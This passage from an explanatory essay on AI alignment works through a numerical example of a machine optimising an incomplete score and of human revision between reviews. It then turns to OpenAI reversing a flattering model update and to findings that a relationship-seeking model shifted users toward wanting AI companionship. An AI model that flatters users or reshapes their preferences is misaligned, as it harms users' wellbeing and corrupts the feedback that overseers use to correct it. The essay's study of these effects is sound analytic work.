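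Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves everything outside its score unchanged. If the town were spending only 60 of its 100 units, 20 on *a* and 40 on *b*, the machine could put the spare 40 into *a* and raise welfare from 10.8 to 14.1. If all 100 units were already in use, the machine could do nothing. They accept that it would be very difficult to build a machine that avoids affecting a large and unknown set of things.

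Human revision does best in the table because the town considers both *a* and *b* before each step. At the start, another unit of *a* adds about twice as much to welfare as another unit of *b*, so the town pursues *a*. It stops at 50 of each, where another unit of either adds the same amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision improves welfare if the machine wastes nothing, people put what matters most at the time into the score, and the machine does not move too far between reviews. If the town let the machine move 70 units before the first review, it would have 90 of *a* and 10 of *b*, and welfare would be 12.6, lower than at the start.

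OpenAI's reversal was a revision of this sort, and it came quickly because the flattery was obvious within days. The effects that Kirk and colleagues found took weeks to appear, so a company that compares single answers will miss them. To detect them, it would have to follow the same users for months and ask about their friends, sleep and work as well as the product.

Using an AI model may also change the preferences of the people who help revise it. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, participants were more interested in AI companionship than those who had used a reserved one, which might affect their votes on how such models should behave. A company could ask a random group of users to stop using its product for a while, as researchers did with Facebook, and then ask both this group and the remaining users what they want. If the groups disagree, someone still has to decide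 whose answer should guide the next version.
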